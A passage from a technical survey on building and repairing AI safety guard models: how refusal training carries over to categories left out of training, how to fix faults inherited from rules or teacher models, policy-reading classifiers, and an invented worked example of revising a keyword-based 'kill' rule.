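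Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, narrowed the training data much further. They fine-tuned a small model on answers revised according to a constitution, using only harassment prompts or only prompts about illegal acts. They removed prompts that also belonged to a chosen test category, such as weapons. The fine-tuned models were still safer than the original model on the removed categories. They tried four constitutions, and the one that worked best with broad training was not always the best with narrow training. A test on familiar categories may therefore not identify the constitution that best handles gaps in the training data.

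Refusal training does not always transfer this well. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) took models that locate things in images and trained them to refuse requests involving social bias. The models refused 78.5% of requests in one test of direct harm, but only 25.6% in another. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), the accuracy of a guard that checks web agents' actions against a policy fell only from about 93% to 90.8% in a domain left out of training, though that experiment tested a new setting more than a new kind of harm.

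In a related experiment, *ProGuard* (2025) removes half the categories from the list a trained guard is using and checks whether the guard recognises that some unsafe content no longer fits any category on it. Most guards struggled to do so. A guard that recognises this could at least send unfamiliar harms to a person for review.

Islam and Surdeanu removed training examples without changing the written rules, as did Del Pinal and colleagues. A full test would edit the rules and then use the edited rules for labelling, generation or grading. It should delete several categories one at a time, including some that don't closely resemble any other, and repeat each training run. If the rules label data, the test also needs two versions, one that leaves prompts that no longer match any rule out of training and one that labels them harmless. The published experiments resemble the first version,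 which is probably less damaging.

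## Repairing inherited faults

The right repair depends on whether a fault came from the rules, the teacher that applied them, or the student. Comparing the student with one trained on clean labels can show whether the fault would have appeared anyway.

| Fault | Repair | Cost | New fault it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule is wrong or missing | Correct the rule and regenerate the data | New labels or examples, then retraining | A broad exception lets threats through |
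| The teacher mislabels a known kind of case | Override those labels | Somebody has to know where the teacher fails | Mistakes in the replacement labels |
| The errors are scattered or unknown | Add a small human-labelled set | Expert time | Uneven coverage of rare harms |
| A checker has a blind spot | Add a second checker that fails differently | Extra computing | More false flags or more missed threats |
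| The student copies surface patterns | Change the student or stop training earlier | New training runs, and clean labels to compare them | The new student's own errors, or rare rules left unlearned |

### Correcting the rule, the labels or the student

Correcting the rule also protects later models trained on the same rules. But the developer has to regenerate every label or example that the old rule affected. Otherwise the student trains on contradictory labels, and the wrong ones may outnumber the right ones.

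*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to improve a policy and its labels together. CoPE is a model with nine billion parameters that labels content according to a written policy. The researchers drafted each policy and had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing its meaning. A labelling tool built on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same content. People reviewed only the items whose labels differed, then corrected the labels and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the agreement between the two versions, measured by F1, exceeded 0.9.

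This saves a lot of human labelling, but nobody reviews a mistake that the tool makes under both wordings. A harm missing from the original policy will also be missing from the reworded one.

Overriding labels takes less work if the developer already knows where the teacher fails, although overriding Llama Guard's labels made no measurable difference to average scores. When the developer doesn't know, a few clean labels help, and cases on which two models or two wordings disagree are good ones to label. Some other cases should be labelled too, to catch blind spots that both models or both wordings share.

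A second checker helps only if it fails on different cases. Suppose two guard models each miss 20% of threats and flag 3% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent. If either guard can block a prompt, together they miss 4% of threats but flag 5.9% of harmless prompts. If the system blocks only prompts that both guards flag, false flags fall below 0.1%, but it misses 36% of threats. Two guards trained on the same rule's labels might miss the same threats, and then the second would add almost nothing. The second image checker worked because it checked for contact between objects, which the box rule did not.

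A developer can also change the student model or stop training earlier, as in the weak-supervision experiments, but usually needs clean labels to tell whether either change helped.

### Using the teacher to estimate errors

In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) propose a way to keep a student from copying its teacher's systematic errors. They train the teacher to estimate the student's remaining errors, instead of training the student to imitate the teacher.

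The method starts with inputs that have true labels, called source data, and a second set of inputs without labels, called target data. The student has to do well on the target data. In each round, the developer calculates the student's error on every source input, which for squared loss is its prediction minus the true label. The developer then trains the teacher to predict those errors and uses it to estimate the student's errors on the target inputs. Finally, the student's predictions move in the direction that should reduce the estimated errors:

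new student = Prox(old student's predictions − η × teacher's estimate of their errors)

Here η sets the size of the step. Prox means refitting the student to the adjusted predictions, with a penalty that favours simpler students.

Suppose the correct score for a prompt is 10, and the teacher always predicts half the true value. A student that imitates the teacher learns to answer 5 and stays there. With the new method, the teacher estimates the student's error instead. A student that starts at 0 has an error of −10, which the teacher estimates as −5. If η is 1 and there is no penalty, the student moves to 5. Its error is now −5, the teacher estimates −2.5, and the student moves to 7.5, then to 8.75, and continues towards 10. The teacher is as biased as before, but the error it estimates shrinks with each step.

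This works only if the teacher detects at least part of the error. If the teacher always estimated zero error on veiled threats, the student's verdicts on them would not improve.

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference can be large. They analyse kernel ridge regression, a way of fitting smooth functions with a penalty for complexity, and construct problems in which the teacher has a fixed bias. As the labelled source data grow, the new method's error shrinks towards zero at the best possible rate, while the imitating student's error stays above a fixed level whatever penalty the developer chooses. Stopping training early often acts much like such a penalty, so it may have the same limitation, although the theorem does not cover it.

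They also tested the method on photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, using small neural networks as deliberately limited teachers. The target images were pixelated or blurred to varying degrees. Plain imitation did slightly better when the corruption was mild, but the new method did better when it was heavy. On heavily blurred images, the gain was much larger with the more limited teacher.

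A safety team may find these assumptions hard to meet. The source data need true labels, and the same prompt has to deserve the same label in both sets. The main error bounds also assume convexity, which neural networks generally lack, though the method worked with some neural networks in the experiments. The teacher has to learn a new task in every round, so it can't be a fixed keyword list or a guard model that the developer can't retrain. A developer with true labels could also train the student on them directly, but the photograph experiment did not include that comparison.

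### Keeping the rules readable at run time

An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from examples labeled under it. Developers have tried two ways of giving a model the policy's text.

OpenAI used the first with its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how the developers put the relevant safety policy in a model's instructions and collected responses whose reasoning referred to it. They then removed the policy from the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text, so that it learned to recall the policy as well as apply it. During later reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scored the answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests.

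The finished model relies on its memory of the policy, so changing a rule still requires retraining. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, later applied the method to small open models, with seven reasoning models as teachers and six other models as students. Their results suggest that the students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behaviour from their base models. A larger teacher did not always produce a safer student.

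When the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt, many of the prompts that drew an unsafe answer drew safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers also produced internal activity more like the base model's than the safe ones did. Choosing the answer whose activity least resembled the base model's reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. However, this method requires several answers to every prompt, and scores fell by about 11% on general knowledge and 8% on school mathematics. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the results, so the evaluation could easily have missed the filter's blind spots.

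Detailed rules can also lead a model to react to particular words. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a long list of safety rules and a short instruction with worked cases. Three open models became less helpful on harmless requests when given the long list. The researchers suggest that the rules made the models focus on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs. They also think the list drew attention away from harms that weren't on it.

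Training Llama 3 8B on reasoning based on the detailed rules reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 44% to 38%, while training it on reasoning based on cases reduced the rate to 30%. For a second model, the results of the two kinds of training differed by only about one percentage point. Putting the rules or cases in the instructions without any training made Llama 3 8B more vulnerable to the same attack, which succeeded 78% of the time with the detailed rules and 72% with the cases.

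The second approach uses a guard model trained to read whatever policy it receives. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which reason about whether a piece of content violates the policy they are given. A developer can change a rule by editing the policy text, without retraining the model.

In an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy supplied, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% and a reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 43.2%. OpenAI's technical report on the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better, but gives no figures for that comparison.

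Reading the policy each time also takes a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total computing to safety reasoning. For some subjects, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content for the slower, policy-reading model to review. Harmful content that the classifiers miss never reaches that model, so this arrangement depends on their missing very little.

CoPE can be compared more directly with fixed-category classifiers. On its developers' own hate-speech test, its F1 score was 91%, against 74% for Llama Guard 3 and 80% for Google's ShieldGemma. On an outside test, CoPE scored 84%, Llama Guard 3 83% and ShieldGemma 82%. Much of CoPE's lead on the first test may therefore reflect a mismatch between the test policies and the categories the other two models had learned. Even so, a model that takes its policy as input can match a specialised classifier on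 a familiar kind of harm and adapt when the definition changes.

That advantage disappears if the model ignores the policy text and applies its usual standard of harm. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues labelled the same content under many policies, from permissive to strict, so that no single standard would fit the training data. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly uses 1,908 pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. *Shieldstral* (2026) pairs the same text with a category that it violates and a closely related one that it does not.

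Such training may make gaps in the policy more serious. If a policy forbids only explicit threats, a model that follows it exactly should allow "Tell her she won't live to see Friday". A model that also uses what it learned about harm elsewhere might flag the message anyway. The developer can close the gap by editing the policy, but has to notice it first.

### Exceptions and newly defined terms

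Real policies have exceptions, conditions and their own definitions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply them, using 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation came with three policies. The first had about 16 rules that a model could judge separately. The second added exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can impose stricter requirements, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third had about 33 rules written in invented terms that the policy defined, so that models could not rely on familiar ideas of harm.

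Each conversation typically broke five to seven rules, and models had to identify exactly which ones. The table gives the share of conversations in which they did.

| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Newly defined terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
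| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This scoring is severe, since one mistake among 33 rules counts as a failure. The paper also reports how far each model's list of broken rules differed from the correct one. Those figures imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged roughly 4% of individual rules under each of the first two policies and 6% to 9% under the third. Most of its drop between the first two columns may therefore come from having more rules to get right. The unfamiliar definitions seem to have caused more errors per rule.

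gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, together with the relevant parts of the policy, than when it had to read the whole policy. It can apparently apply many exceptions but has trouble applying them when the policy is long. A developer could split the policy in the same way, but this would require about 30 checks per conversation.

Some of the mistakes resemble those of a keyword rule. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could treat a chatbot's mention of something forbidden as an endorsement, even when the chatbot was rejecting it or reporting someone else's view. Models also applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply.

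The benchmark has no human scores for comparison, and language models wrote its policies and supplied most of the labels. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the models' validation decisions. But if even 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would match the full answer for a 33-rule policy only about half the time.

### Repairing the "kill" rule

Suppose a developer has trained a guard model on labels from the "kill" rule and tests it on 500 gold prompts, 100 of each of five kinds. All numbers here are invented. The guard flags 72 of the 100 harmless prompts that contain "kill", including the Python question. A guard trained on clean labels flags only 8, so most of the fault probably came from the rule. The first guard also misses 85 of the 100 veiled threats, while the second misses 40.

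The developer rewrites the rule to describe the harm. An exception for prompts that contain "process" would be the quickest correction, but it would let through "What process should I follow to kill my neighbour?" The new rule flags any prompt that threatens a person, openly or by implication, or asks for help injuring one. It does not flag requests about stopping programs, controlling pests or playing violent games.

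A keyword filter can't apply this rule, so a language model relabels the training data under two wordings of it, and a person settles the cases where the labels differ. The developer relabels all the old prompts, because the guard would otherwise keep learning from the original labels that "kill" means harm.

Next, the developer adds pairs of prompts with similar wording and different meanings. For example, the developer pairs "How do I kill a frozen app?" with "How do I kill a rude landlord?", and "Tell him he won't see another birthday" with "Tell him he won't see another bus tonight". Other pairs change the wording but keep the same label, such as requests to kill and to poison a neighbour. The developer includes both harmful and harmless prompts because adding only harmless ones could teach the guard that "kill" signals safety, while adding only attacks could increase over-refusal, as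 it did for Sharma and colleagues. The developer keeps the gold prompts out of the training data.

The developer then retrains from the original base model, because training the faulty guard further might preserve some of its old behaviour. The developer keeps the other settings the same, which makes it easier to attribute any change to the new data.

| Kind of prompt (100 of each) | Errors before | Errors after |
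|---|---|---|
| Harmless, containing "kill" | 72 | 9 |
| Threats containing "kill" | 2 | 7 |
| Threats with other violent words | 40 | 18 |
| Veiled threats | 85 | 52 |
| Other harmless prompts | 1 | 1 |

Total errors fall from 200 to 87, but the new guard misses more of the threats that contain "kill". The developer compares the two guards prompt by prompt to look for regressions, which are cases that the old guard got right and the new one gets wrong. Among these threats, the new guard fixes one old error and makes six new ones. That could be chance, so the developer reads all six. Four are real threats between people playing an online game, such as "Beat me again and I'll come to your house and kill you", so the exception for games is too broad.

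The developer limits the exception to violence against characters in the game, adds pairs of in-game and real threats, relabels the affected prompts and retrains. Suppose the guard now misses three threats that contain "kill" instead of seven, but flags 11 harmless prompts with the word instead of nine. The developer has to decide whether catching four more threats is worth flagging two more harmless prompts. A final check requires new gold prompts because the old ones influenced the repair. About half the veiled threats still get through, so the developer probably needs more human-written examples of them or a second checker.

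The developer could have skipped the relabelling and retraining by using a guard that reads its policy at run time. But the first version of the game exception would probably have let through the same threats, so the developer would still have needed to retest the old cases.
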